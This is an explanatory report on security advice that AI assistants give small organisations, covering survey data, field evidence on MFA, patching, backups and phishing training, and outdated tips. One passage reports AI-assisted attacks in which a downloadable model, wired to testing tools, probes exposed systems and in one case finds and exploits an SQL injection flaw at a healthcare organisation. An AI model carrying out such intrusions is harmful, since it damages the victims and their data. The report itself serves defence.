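# How AI assistants should give security advice to small organisations without experts

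## Who asks for security advice, and why are small organisations hard to advise?

General AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, that answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. People who run charities, shops, clinics and clubs use them for letters, contracts and marketing, and some also ask how to keep attackers out of their email and bank accounts. A useful answer has to be correct and has to suit people who have little money, little time and no colleague who could tell good advice from bad.

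A small organisation is a business, charity, club or practice with few staff and nobody whose job is security. Researchers have no agreed size limit. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a systematic review of 77 studies, found various definitions and used the European Commission's, which covers organisations with up to 250 employees. British government statisticians call a business with one to nine employees "micro" and one with 10 to 49 "small", but classify charities by income. A large American survey sets the limit at 1,000 staff. A percentage for "small businesses" may therefore describe a hairdresser or a company with its own IT department, and figures from different surveys are rarely directly comparable.

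The manager of a charity with eight staff might ask an AI assistant, "How do we protect ourselves?" The charity's email is in the cloud, which means it is stored on a provider's computers and staff reach it over the internet. The charity also keeps a database of donors and has a bookkeeper who pays its invoices. The manager can spend two hours a month and £500 a year on security, which is 24 hours a year and about £62 per member of staff.

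### What can go wrong

Many security problems start with phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that looks trustworthy to get the reader to give up a password, open a harmful file or send money. The charity's bookkeeper might get an email about a shared document that links to a fake copy of the email provider's sign-in page. If the bookkeeper enters the password there, the attacker gets it.

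If the provider requires only a password, the attacker can now sign in as the bookkeeper, which is called account takeover. Taking over an email account tends to lead to the takeover of other accounts, because other services send their password-reset links there. The attacker may also only read messages for a while.

Attackers can use what they read in an organisation's email to commit payment fraud. For example, an attacker who has seen a real invoice from a charity's landlord writes to the bookkeeper, from a stolen account or a lookalike address, to say that the landlord's bank details have changed. The bookkeeper then pays a genuine bill into the thief's account. The computers have worked normally throughout, so antivirus software may not detect anything.

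Ransomware is software that scrambles an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money to unscramble them. Many gangs copy the files first and threaten to publish them, which would expose the names and addresses of the charity's donors.

### How often it happens

The best figures come from a British survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. It covered random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 registered charities between August and December 2025. 43% of businesses and 28% of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The figures were 42% for businesses with fewer than ten employees and 22% for charities with incomes under £100,000.

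| Reported in the past twelve months | All businesses | All charities |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38% | 25% |
| Someone impersonating the organisation or its staff | 12% | 7% |
| Viruses, spyware and similar | 7% | 3% |
| Hacking of online bank accounts, or attempts | 3% | 1% |
| Takeover of a website, email or social media account, or attempts | 2% | 1% |
| Ransomware | 1% | 1% |
| Fraud that followed from a breach or attack | 3% | 1% |

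These numbers include attempts. The survey counts phishing even if a member of staff only receives a fraudulent email, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. Only 19% of affected businesses and 11% of affected charities reported any of the bad outcomes listed in the survey, which ranged from lost access to files to stolen money. That is roughly 8% of all businesses and 3% of all charities in a year.

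The typical cost was also low, with a median of £0 for an organisation's most disruptive incident. Where an incident had a real outcome, the median was £560 for businesses and £150 for charities, though one business in ten put the cost at £10,000 or more and one charity in ten at £2,000 or more. For the eight-person charity, £2,000 is four years' budget. DSIT and the Home Office warn that a survey of this size captures very expensive incidents poorly, and that organisations can report only what they noticed. Large businesses were far more likely to report incidents (69%) than micro ones, which may be partly because they are better at detecting them.

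American figures are higher. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, produced the *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covering 1,000 business leaders in ten industries. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) reports that 50.5% had a confirmed or suspected incident in the past year, and another 5.6% did not know whether they had had one. "Suspected" is a loose term and the sample includes firms of several hundred people, so the British numbers are the better guide for a charity of eight.

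### The basic controls

A control is any measure meant to prevent or limit a security incident. It can be a product, a setting or an office rule, such as phoning a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to sign in. A fake site can still collect the code and pass it on within seconds. Passkeys prevent this because they are sign-in credentials, stored on a device, that work only on the genuine site.

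Patching means installing updates that fix known weaknesses in software. Hardening means removing or closing services, settings and accounts that an attacker could use. At the charity, that might mean closing the login of a volunteer who left two years ago. Backups are spare copies of data, which need to be stored where an attack on the originals cannot reach them.

Plenty of organisations already have some of this. DSIT and the Home Office found that 74% of businesses and 57% of charities had cloud backups. Two-factor authentication, the usual form of MFA, was used by 47% of businesses and 38% of charities, and 34% and 20% had a policy of patching within 14 days. In the American sample, the shortfall was more in how firms used their controls. SecureWorld reports that 86.8% had MFA but only 51.1% required it on all key business accounts, and that 88.4% had backups but only 61.4% had tested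 them. If an assistant recommends "MFA and backups" to these leaders, many will think they have finished, including a good number who haven't required MFA on all key accounts or tested their backups.

### How many use an assistant

Estimates of AI use vary widely. SecureWorld reports that 87.3% of the American sample used AI. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, 20% reported using none. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were the most used tools among firms of every size. In Britain, DSIT and the Home Office found that 21% of businesses and 18% of charities had adopted any AI tools, while 45% of businesses and 57% of charities thought AI was irrelevant to them.

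The British fieldwork dates from late 2025, which may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. A trustee who asks ChatGPT questions on a personal phone could truthfully answer that the charity has not "adopted" AI.

A third estimate comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells ChatGPT. *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) counted at least four million people in the United States who used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. Among those already running one, marketing and copywriting made up 26% of the activity, customer communication 11% and legal and compliance questions 10%. None of these figures isolates security questions. Still, an owner who already asks ChatGPT about contracts and complaints will quite likely ask it about a suspicious email too.

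### Why the advice is hard to give

The person asking for security advice usually runs the rest of the organisation too. When DSIT and the Home Office asked for whoever was most responsible for security at a micro business, they reached a chief executive in 22% of cases, an owner in 16%, and someone in an IT role in 3%. At charities, they reached a trustee, usually an unpaid volunteer, in 35% of cases. Only 14% of micro businesses had run any security training in the past year. Money is also short. One small health and social care business told the interviewers that it could not simply say "here's 18 grand, go and buy new computer systems".

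*Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* lists three main obstacles in the research: owners do not know the risks, know little about security, and cannot afford much. It suggests that the lack of knowledge underlies the other two. That is plausible, but the review also finds that studies in this field keep repeating early findings without testing them, so the causal order is closer to a hypothesis than a result. The review has stronger evidence that big security standards, such as ISO 27001, are unsuitable for small firms, since repeated studies that tried them there reached that conclusion.

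Many small organisations also have an outside provider do much of their security work. DSIT and the Home Office report that 44% of micro businesses, 64% of small businesses and 25% of charities use one, and one small-business chief executive told them that the IT provider "has the final say". An assistant's instructions for changing a setting are useless if only the provider can sign in as administrator.

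Chang, Heller and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence from the owner's side in *Mind the Gap*, interviewing 21 people who made the security decisions at Israeli firms with 6 to 100 employees and surveying another 322. Of the 14 interviewees with no IT experience, 12 used an outside security consultant. Almost all had backups or kept everything in the cloud, but most did not care to know how this worked, and they tended to believe that anything in the cloud was backed up and secure. Some had given up on training staff because they could not see where the problem came from. The stakes could be high even in a small office. One interviewee in financial services had 300 clients and logged in to their bank accounts for tax work, sometimes with the power to move money.

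Before chatbots, these people had no good place to ask for security advice. Only 44% of British businesses and 31% of charities had sought outside guidance on security in the past year, and among the poorest charities the share had fallen from 32% to 21%. IT providers were the most common source. Only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body, and only 13% of micro and small businesses had heard of its free starter guide. One proprietor had asked the grandchildren for help but found that they went "too deep".

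The most important constraint for an AI assistant is that the person asking cannot check the answer. A café owner can read a menu that ChatGPT wrote and judge whether it is good. But a charity that follows bad security advice and is not attacked sees the same result as if the advice had been good.

The surveys show how this affects people's judgement. In the American sample, 86.3% rated their confidence in managing cyber risk as medium to very high, and they presumably include many of those with untested backups. In the British survey, the person most responsible for security answered for each business, and 22% did not know whether the business had insurance against cyber incidents.

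Feedback does come after a loss. SecureWorld reports that 74.9% of breached American firms had a documented response plan that they followed, compared with 51.5% of firms that had not been breached. It interprets this to mean that firms prepare only after something has gone wrong. That is probably part of the explanation, but larger firms may also detect more breaches and write more plans.

### The threat at the end of 2026

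The British incident figures predate a change in the attacks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), an NCSC blog post of 24 November, reports "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Johnson (2026) describes the method in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers connect software that professionals built for testing defences to a cheap AI model that anyone can download, which then rapidly tries everything the target exposes to the internet.

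Johnson also recounts a case from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes the model had found and used an SQL injection flaw, a well-known mistake that lets text typed by a visitor run as a command on a website's database.

AI-driven attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but they exploit old weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes officials as saying that AI "does not make established cyber security controls obsolete". The attacks are also noisy, so anyone who is watching can detect them fairly easily. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that three weeks earlier Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive,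 had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents and blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long.

Small organisations can no longer assume that they are not worth an attacker's time, because when an attempt takes very little time or money, an attacker hardly needs to choose between targets. By December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was warning that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

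The officials' most encouraging claim in November, that good practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen, needs some care when applied to a charity of eight people. Their idea of good practice includes "zero trust", which means designing systems to check every request for access, even from inside the organisation. A charity this small won't build that in two hours a month. The claim is also more about attacks on exposed systems than about a convincing email to a bookkeeper. However, the charity exposes very little, and its email provider patches its own servers. The problems left for the manager to find are fairly ordinary, such as a website plug-in that nobody has updated since 2023 or a departed volunteer's login that still works.

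## Which protections are known to work?

A control works if organisations that use it have fewer incidents, or less damage, than they would have had without it. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without it, so a year with no incidents after the eight-person charity turns on MFA proves very little. Researchers have to find something to compare the charity with, and the quality of their evidence depends on how fair that comparison is.

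### From proofs to trials

Computer scientists can prove mathematically that a model of a system is secure, but the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the system matches the model. For example, a designer might prove that an attacker has almost no chance of guessing a sign-in code, but a bookkeeper could still type that code into a fake page.

Other researchers work through hypothetical cases. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, discuss a test by Such et al. (2019) of Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme of basic controls. The researchers invented four firms and drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand real ones. Of the 137 that could have affected the firms, the Cyber Essentials controls at least partly mitigated all but two (98.5%).

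It would be wrong to tell a charity that Cyber Essentials stops 98.5% of attacks. The figure comes from a test on a random sample of software vulnerabilities, and the test assumed that firms install patches promptly, which they often don't. But attackers only ever use about 5% of vulnerabilities, and they prefer the ones that give the most access for the least work. The sample also leaves out attacks that don't need a software vulnerability, such as a convincing email about the landlord's new bank details.

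Field data avoid these problems because they come from real organisations exposed to real attackers. Insurance claims are particularly useful because a claim usually means that somebody lost money. An insurer or broker can compare its clients' claims with what they said about their controls. Researchers can also scan an organisation's servers from outside, which gives good data about internet-facing systems but none about the rest. Questionnaires can cover the rest if people fill them in accurately.

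All of these comparisons share a weakness that statisticians call confounding. A firm that patches quickly probably also has better technicians, a bigger budget and a boss who cares about security, and any of those could be the real reason for its good record. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the protection at random, so that the two groups are alike on average. Woods and Seymour found no such trial among the studies they reviewed. Phishing training is the big exception to this lack of trials, because an employer can send its own fake phishing emails and count who clicks.

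An adviser needs to grade each piece of advice as supported, conditional or contested. Supported advice is backed by field evidence or clear agreement among experts. Conditional advice is right for some users or threats but wrong or wasteful for others. Informed experts disagree about contested advice. Each grade also needs a date, because controls can become less useful as attacks and products change.

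### What eighteen field studies found

Woods works at the University of Edinburgh, and both he and Seymour work for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance. They searched academic reviews and industry white papers for studies that used data from real systems exposed to real attackers and examined security controls, procedures or technologies. The studies also had to measure an outcome that mattered to the organisation as a whole, so a test of whether antivirus software spots a particular virus did not qualify. They discarded studies from before 2017.

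That left 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia, with 128 variables between them. The studies' measures differed too much for Woods and Seymour to average the effects as a medical review might. Instead, they looked at which controls ranked near the top within each study, and whether the same ones did so across studies.

Attack surface came first, meaning everything an attacker can reach and try, which hardening shrinks. Among very large American companies, those with more open ports (entry points for network traffic) showed more signs of compromise. Organisations that offered risky services to the internet were more likely to have computers that criminals controlled remotely. An insurance broker found that firms with a certain kind of hardening were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident.

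However, attack surface partly reflects an organisation's size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The top-ranked factor therefore includes some things an organisation can change, but also its size, which it mostly can't change, and a charity of eight people already has a small attack surface.

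Patching speed came second fairly consistently across data from different companies. Coalition found that clients with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and clients using software that its maker no longer fixes were 3.69 times more likely to make one. This evidence supports advising automatic updates, because several data sets agree and it is obvious how updates would help. The exact size of the benefit for a small office is unknown.

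Below these two, the evidence gets thinner:

- **Email in the cloud.** The insurer At-Bay reported claims from 0.19% of firms that ran their own Microsoft Exchange email server, 0.14% of those on Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those on Google's. The average for all firms was 0.12%, so Microsoft's cloud customers were still slightly above it. This is conditional advice, as it matters only to an organisation that still runs its own server.
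- **Remote-access software.** Coalition's clients with exposed devices from Fortinet, which makes equipment for connecting to an office network from outside, were three times as likely to claim. Another study found 2.6 times the risk of ransomware with a different supplier, Pulse Secure. Neither result supports a general rule for or against such connections.
- **Backups.** Ransomware victims with backups were as likely to pay the ransom as victims without them. Victims who could actually recover their data paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% of those who couldn't. The result is close to a tautology, but it fits the American survey in which many firms had backups that they had never tested.
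- **A bundle of basics.** Firms in an Israeli survey that used six easy controls reported attacks in 42% of cases, against 80% for the rest. The six were a strong password policy, updates, two-factor authentication, software that watches computers for attacks, no abandoned software, and encryption. The survey cannot show which of the six did the work.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They found little evidence that any particular security product works, and more evidence that maintenance does. They trust this result more because companies with something to sell produced much of the data, and maintenance is hard to sell.

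A different method gives a different list. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) wanted a short set of controls for local governments, which also have little money. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* explains how CACR staff scored each control by how many of three sources included it. The sources came from the non-profit CIS, Microsoft and the Australian government, and all had documented methods. Of the twelve controls that scored highest, three are about MFA, and others cover secure settings, unused default accounts and isolated backups. The only software updates they cover are those for anti-malware software. An assistant that cites evidence for a ranking of controls should therefore name the source.

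### What "5.58 times less likely" means

The figure for hardening comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) by Marsh McLennan, which arranges insurance for companies and sees their claims. Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a long questionnaire with a year of incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the share of firms answering "no" that had an incident by the share of firms answering "yes" that had one. A ratio above one means that firms with the control were less likely to have had an incident.

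| Control | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all computers (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
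| Opening email attachments in isolation first | 1.56 | 75% |
| MFA in all three places asked about | 1.44 | not given |

Ratios like these are hard to judge without a starting risk. Suppose a charity has a 4% chance of a serious incident in a year (an invented figure). If the ratios measured cause and effect, "5.58 times less likely" would reduce the risk to 0.7% (4 divided by 5.58), and "1.4 times less likely" would reduce it to 2.9%. Among 1,000 such charities, hardening would reduce incidents from 40 a year to 7, and MFA would reduce them to 29. So even MFA, at the bottom of the table, would prevent 11 incidents a year, which is quite good for a setting that usually costs nothing.

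The ratios also do not multiply. Marsh McLennan warns against combining them this way, because it considered each control in isolation and firms that have one tend to have the others. Multiplying the top three would wrongly give a factor of about 36 and a risk of 0.1%.

There is good reason to doubt that the 5.58 figure measures cause and effect. Nearly all the firms (96%) had this kind of hardening, and 9.6% of all firms had an incident during the year. If both percentages describe the same firms, then about 8% of those with hardening had an incident, compared with about 45% of those without it. Only one firm in 25 lacked hardening. A company that cannot enforce settings on its own computers, when nearly all its peers can, probably has many other problems, and those could also lead to incidents.

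Oddly, patching the worst flaws within a week was also associated with a smaller benefit than patching the next-worst flaws that quickly. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* suggests that a week is too slow for the worst flaws because attackers exploit them so quickly. That may be right, but only 24% of firms patched the next-worst flaws within a week, so the larger benefit may partly reflect how well run those firms are.

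### The MFA puzzle

MFA's place at the bottom of that table is surprising given the results for individual accounts. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's sign-in service over five months of 2022. They estimated that attackers got into 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

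Meyer and colleagues had to estimate these rates because Microsoft cannot investigate every account. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sign-ins and confirmed 15,195 compromised accounts without MFA and 1,525 with it. The researchers then scaled each number up to the whole population, using a method epidemiologists use for under-reported events. This multiplied the first number by about 466 and the second by about 39, so a tenfold difference in confirmed cases became a 119-fold difference. The 99% figure therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of those multipliers.

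Their second test is simpler and more convincing. They found 7,861 accounts with MFA that attackers had tried to enter using leaked passwords. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%. All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, but MFA clearly gives some protection if it stops attackers who already have the password.

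Marsh McLennan, however, found that MFA gave a reduction of only 1.44 times for whole organisations. Woods and Seymour describe it as the least effective of the eleven controls in that study. This description is a little misleading, because the questionnaire has hundreds of questions and MFA was compared with only the ten controls that had the highest ratios.

Partial roll-out, the explanation Marsh McLennan prefers, probably accounts for some of the gap, because an attacker needs only one account without MFA. Requiring MFA for remote logins alone had a ratio of 1.25, and only firms that also required it for administrator accounts and the most sensitive data reached 1.44. But partial roll-out can't explain why the ratios for administrator accounts and sensitive data were 0.85 and 0.84, which means that firms with MFA there had *more* incidents than firms without it.

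The negative results look more like chance or confounding. Marsh McLennan gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell which. Firms that expect attacks, such as banks, tend to buy more protection and still get attacked more. Confounding can also make MFA look more effective than it is. One study found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. MFA doesn't help restore files after an attack, so Woods and Seymour suspect the firms that had it were better run in general.

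Stronger attackers are another possibility. A 2019 Google study, which Meyer and colleagues cite, found that extra sign-in checks stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. If a broker's clients are large companies that attract determined criminals, MFA will fail more often for them than for a village charity.

Both findings may also be right, because they count different things. An insurance claim can start with an unpatched server, a hacked supplier or a fake invoice from a lookalike address, and MFA stops none of these. Suppose that 31 of every 100 claims made without MFA start with a stolen password, and that MFA would prevent 99% of those. About 69.3 claims would remain, so going without MFA would mean 1.44 times as many claims. The 31 is invented, but the arithmetic shows that MFA can prevent nearly all claims that start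 with a stolen password and still reduce an organisation's total claims only modestly.

The account-level results are more relevant to the eight-person charity, whose main exposure is a handful of email accounts. The evidence supports advising MFA on every email account, but it doesn't support the claim that MFA prevents 99% of incidents.

### Marsh's update in 2025

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise two years later. Hardening still came first, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), followed by software that detects attacks on staff computers, then logging and monitoring, then staff training and phishing tests. Planning how to respond to an incident came fifth, although the subheading of Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) says it "tops" the list.

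The emphasis had moved from having controls to using them fully. Each additional 25% of a firm's computers with detection software was associated with a further 10% decrease in the likelihood of a breach. Firms using phishing-resistant MFA, such as passkeys, were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms using weaker kinds. This small difference is between forms of MFA, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having MFA over having none.

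By then it was hard to use this kind of data to study whether MFA prevents breaches, because 90% to 100% of the firms had it, according to Risk & Insurance. When nearly everyone has a control, there are few firms without it to compare against, so it stops predicting who gets breached even if it protects everybody. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) similarly calls MFA "less of a differentiator than in the past". An assistant that took this to mean "MFA matters less now" would give harmful advice to the British charities, most of which still don't use it.

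Response planning shows how weak these correlations can be as evidence. Marsh found that firms which rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A response plan is unlikely to prevent a break-in, although a fast response might keep a small incident from becoming a large one. Marsh thinks that planning encourages better habits elsewhere. But in the American survey of smaller firms, the breached firms were more likely to have a plan. A one-page list of whom to phone is still sensible, though not because of either correlation.

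### Does phishing training work?

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page that explains the mistake. This is called embedded training. Unlike most controls, it has been tested in large experiments, but it remains "a hotly-debated topic", as Dawkins and Haney write in *Beyond the Click*.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees at one company. Embedded training did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and it seemed to make some of them more likely to fall for later emails. Warnings on suspicious emails helped, and so did giving staff a way to report them, because a few quick reports exposed a new attack early.

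The best trial of phishing training so far took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital group. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 staff. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four groups saw training when they clicked, each with a different combination of format (a plain page or an interactive exercise) and content (general tips or tips about that exact email). The control group saw only an error message.

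Trained staff clicked on simulated phishing emails slightly less often than untrained staff, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for factors such as the difficulty of each email, Ho and colleagues estimated a relative reduction of 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

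Suppose each of the charity's eight staff gets ten convincing phishing emails a year. If the hospital's result carried over, training would prevent between one and two clicks across those 80 emails, but an attacker may need only one click to succeed.

The hospital also required a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found that staff who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as staff who were overdue for it.

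The results were weak partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than people who got one and didn't finish. Good training may work on those who take it, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to be careful with email. But people who finished several of the plain pages did worse with each one, so diligence alone doesn't seem to explain the 19%.

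Defenders of training reply that such trials test a half-hearted version of it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 companies in one European group, with just over 1,300 staff in total. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to finish a short course before going back to work. The fake attacks' success rate halved within six months. The companies averaged about 65 staff each, so they were much closer in size to a small organisation than a hospital group is.

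Everyone in Tóth and colleagues' study got the training, so there was no untrained group to compare with. The emails also varied greatly, from one that fooled 36% of recipients to two that fooled nobody. The rate would have fallen even without training if the later emails were easier to spot, or if staff just learned that tests arrive every month. There is also some evidence against the idea that compulsion makes training effective. The hospital's annual course was compulsory and showed no benefit. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up to the 15-month experiment, found small improvements from training, but according to Ho and colleagues' summary, trained staff did no better than staff who only got an email about the consequences of failing again.

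The newest analysis, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable still. It examined 17 fake-email campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking. But after adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences makes people bolder. Some page designs, such as those that clearly asked people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect. Because everyone who clicked saw a page, the data cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the click.

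Advice to buy a phishing-simulation service is contested, and the randomised evidence mostly supports the sceptics. One good argument for these services remains, which is that almost all of these results measure clicks. Ho and colleagues did not measure whether trained staff report attacks faster, and in an office of eight people, one person asking "did anyone else get this?" might help more than avoiding a few clicks. For an organisation with limited money, Ho and colleagues favour technical measures such as hardware keys for MFA, or password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

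### What a charity can infer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations very different from a charity of eight people. The hardening question with the ratio of 5.58 is about tools that apply settings across a whole fleet of computers. A charity with eight laptops has no such tool, and buying one would be a poor use of £500. The reasoning behind the result still applies, though. Attackers exploit services and accounts that nobody needs, so an organisation should remove them. That reasoning supports deleting a departed volunteer's login, although the ratio for that step is unknown. Coalition's figure for companies that run their own Exchange server is even less applicable, since it covers firms with revenues above $100 million.

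Results about individual accounts apply more readily to small organisations. Criminals who buy stolen passwords try them in much the same way on a bank's accounts as on a badminton club's, and MFA interrupts the attempt at the same point.

Commercial interests affect the evidence. Microsoft and Google assessed protections on their own services, and a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product fails. Insurers have less reason to favour one product over another, but they choose what to release and often omit details of their methods. Two employees of the insurer Coalition also wrote a review of 18 studies that includes Coalition's own claims report. For now, vendors are often the only ones who have the data, but some of the hospital researchers asked in a Black Hat talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, whether vendors should be the ones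 to collect and analyse it.

Researchers also study what they can measure. Scanners can count open ports from outside, so there are many results about open ports. The review by Woods and Seymour has no results on the rule of phoning a supplier before changing its bank details, though that might be the most valuable control a charity with one bookkeeper could adopt. An assistant should include the rule in its advice because it is clear how it works and it takes only two minutes, but any percentage the assistant gave for its effectiveness would be made up.

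## Why does good security advice stop being true?

Decayed advice is advice that once helped and now helps less or not at all. It is harder to get rid of than advice that never helped, because it usually has a respectable source. A charity that searches for password rules can still find German government guidance from 2019 that recommends changing passwords regularly, which was the official position at the time.

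### Research overturns it: forced password changes

For decades, employers made staff choose a new password every few months. This made sense because a stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, and a leaked list of passwords may be out of date by the time a criminal gets it. According to Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (2023), many employers settled on 90 days because they thought an attacker could not find a password by trial and error in that time.

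In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) were, as far as they knew, the first to measure the benefit of making people change their passwords regularly. They took the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university and assumed an attacker who already knew one old password. Their program tried small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". If the attacker also had a stolen file to test guesses against, the program found the next password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. It did so for 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average, when the attacker could only try guesses at the login page.

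A forced change still locked the login-page attacker out of about five accounts in six. But it does no good against a thief who does all the damage on the first day, and staff have to choose a new password every 90 days. A 2015 paper from Carleton University, quoted in CIO's *Regular password changes make things worse*, described the security advantages as "relatively minor at best". Critics also say that expiry leads people to choose simpler passwords, but Zhang and colleagues could not test that because they had no comparable accounts without expiry.

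Official bodies took years to drop their advice to change passwords regularly. William Burr, who wrote the 2003 password recommendations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later called this rule outdated and even harmful, according to G DATA's *Changing passwords regularly damages security* (2020). NIST dropped the rule in 2016, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) followed in 2020. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) then changed "should not" to "shall not". A service that follows the standard must not require periodic changes or mixtures of character types, but it must force a change if there is evidence that someone else has the password. A password that is the only protection on an account must have at least 15 characters.

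Passwords themselves had changed very little since 2003. The old rule had probably never helped as much as people thought, and they found this out only by measuring it.

Many organisations kept the rule anyway. Gerlitz and colleagues recruited respondents through the BSI's own newsletter, so they were more likely than most to have heard of the change. In 2023, 45% of them said their companies still forced regular password changes. Some believed this increased security, and some said that another party still required it. Others could not set up the checks for compromised accounts that the BSI recommends instead, and the BSI still allows regular changes as a fallback for them. A charity with cloud email rarely needs the fallback, because the large providers look for suspicious sign-ins. But it may well have a funder that asks about 90-day changes in a questionnaire, and an assistant that only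 calls the rule outdated doesn't help the manager answer it.

### Attackers adapt: padlocks and spelling mistakes

The padlock in a browser's address bar meant that a website used HTTPS, an encrypted connection that stops anyone between the reader and the website from reading or altering the data sent between them. It never showed who ran the website. But in 2015, only about 32% of the pages Firefox users visited supported HTTPS, and free certificates (the files a site needs to use it) were only just becoming available. A criminal setting up a fake bank page for a few days had some reason not to get a certificate, so a missing padlock was probably a useful warning.

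Free certificates removed the reason to trust a site because of its padlock. Gerlitz and colleagues report that nearly 80% of web servers supported HTTPS by 2022. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, the FBI warned the public in 2019 not to trust a site because of its lock icon. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* quotes Google's researchers, who found in 2021 that only 11% of study participants understood precisely what the lock meant. By then, nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. A bookkeeper who checks a fake sign-in page for a padlock will probably find one and feel reassured, so the old tip is now worse than no tip.

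The tip to look for a lock still appears, even on NIST's web page for the 2025 standard by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues. A banner there says a lock means the visitor has "safely connected". This is accurate because the banner refers to addresses ending in .gov, which belong to official bodies. But a visitor who remembers only the lock has learned the 2015 version of the tip.

Spelling mistakes lost their value as a sign of fraudulent email in much the same way, though this claim rests more on reasoning than on data. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone has been able to generate a fluent business email in any major language for free. An attacker who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can also copy the supplier's phrases.

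Suppose a bookkeeper checks 200 unexpected payment requests for obvious mistakes, and 100 of the requests are fraudulent. If 70 of the fraudulent emails and 10 of the genuine ones contain a mistake, 120 emails have none, and 30 of those are fraudulent. The check helps, because an email without mistakes has a 25% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 50% for the whole group. Now suppose only 10 of the fraudulent emails contain a mistake, the same number as the genuine ones. Of the 180 emails without mistakes, 90 are fraudulent, so the chance is still 50% and the check doesn't help. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file works equally well in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how the email is written.

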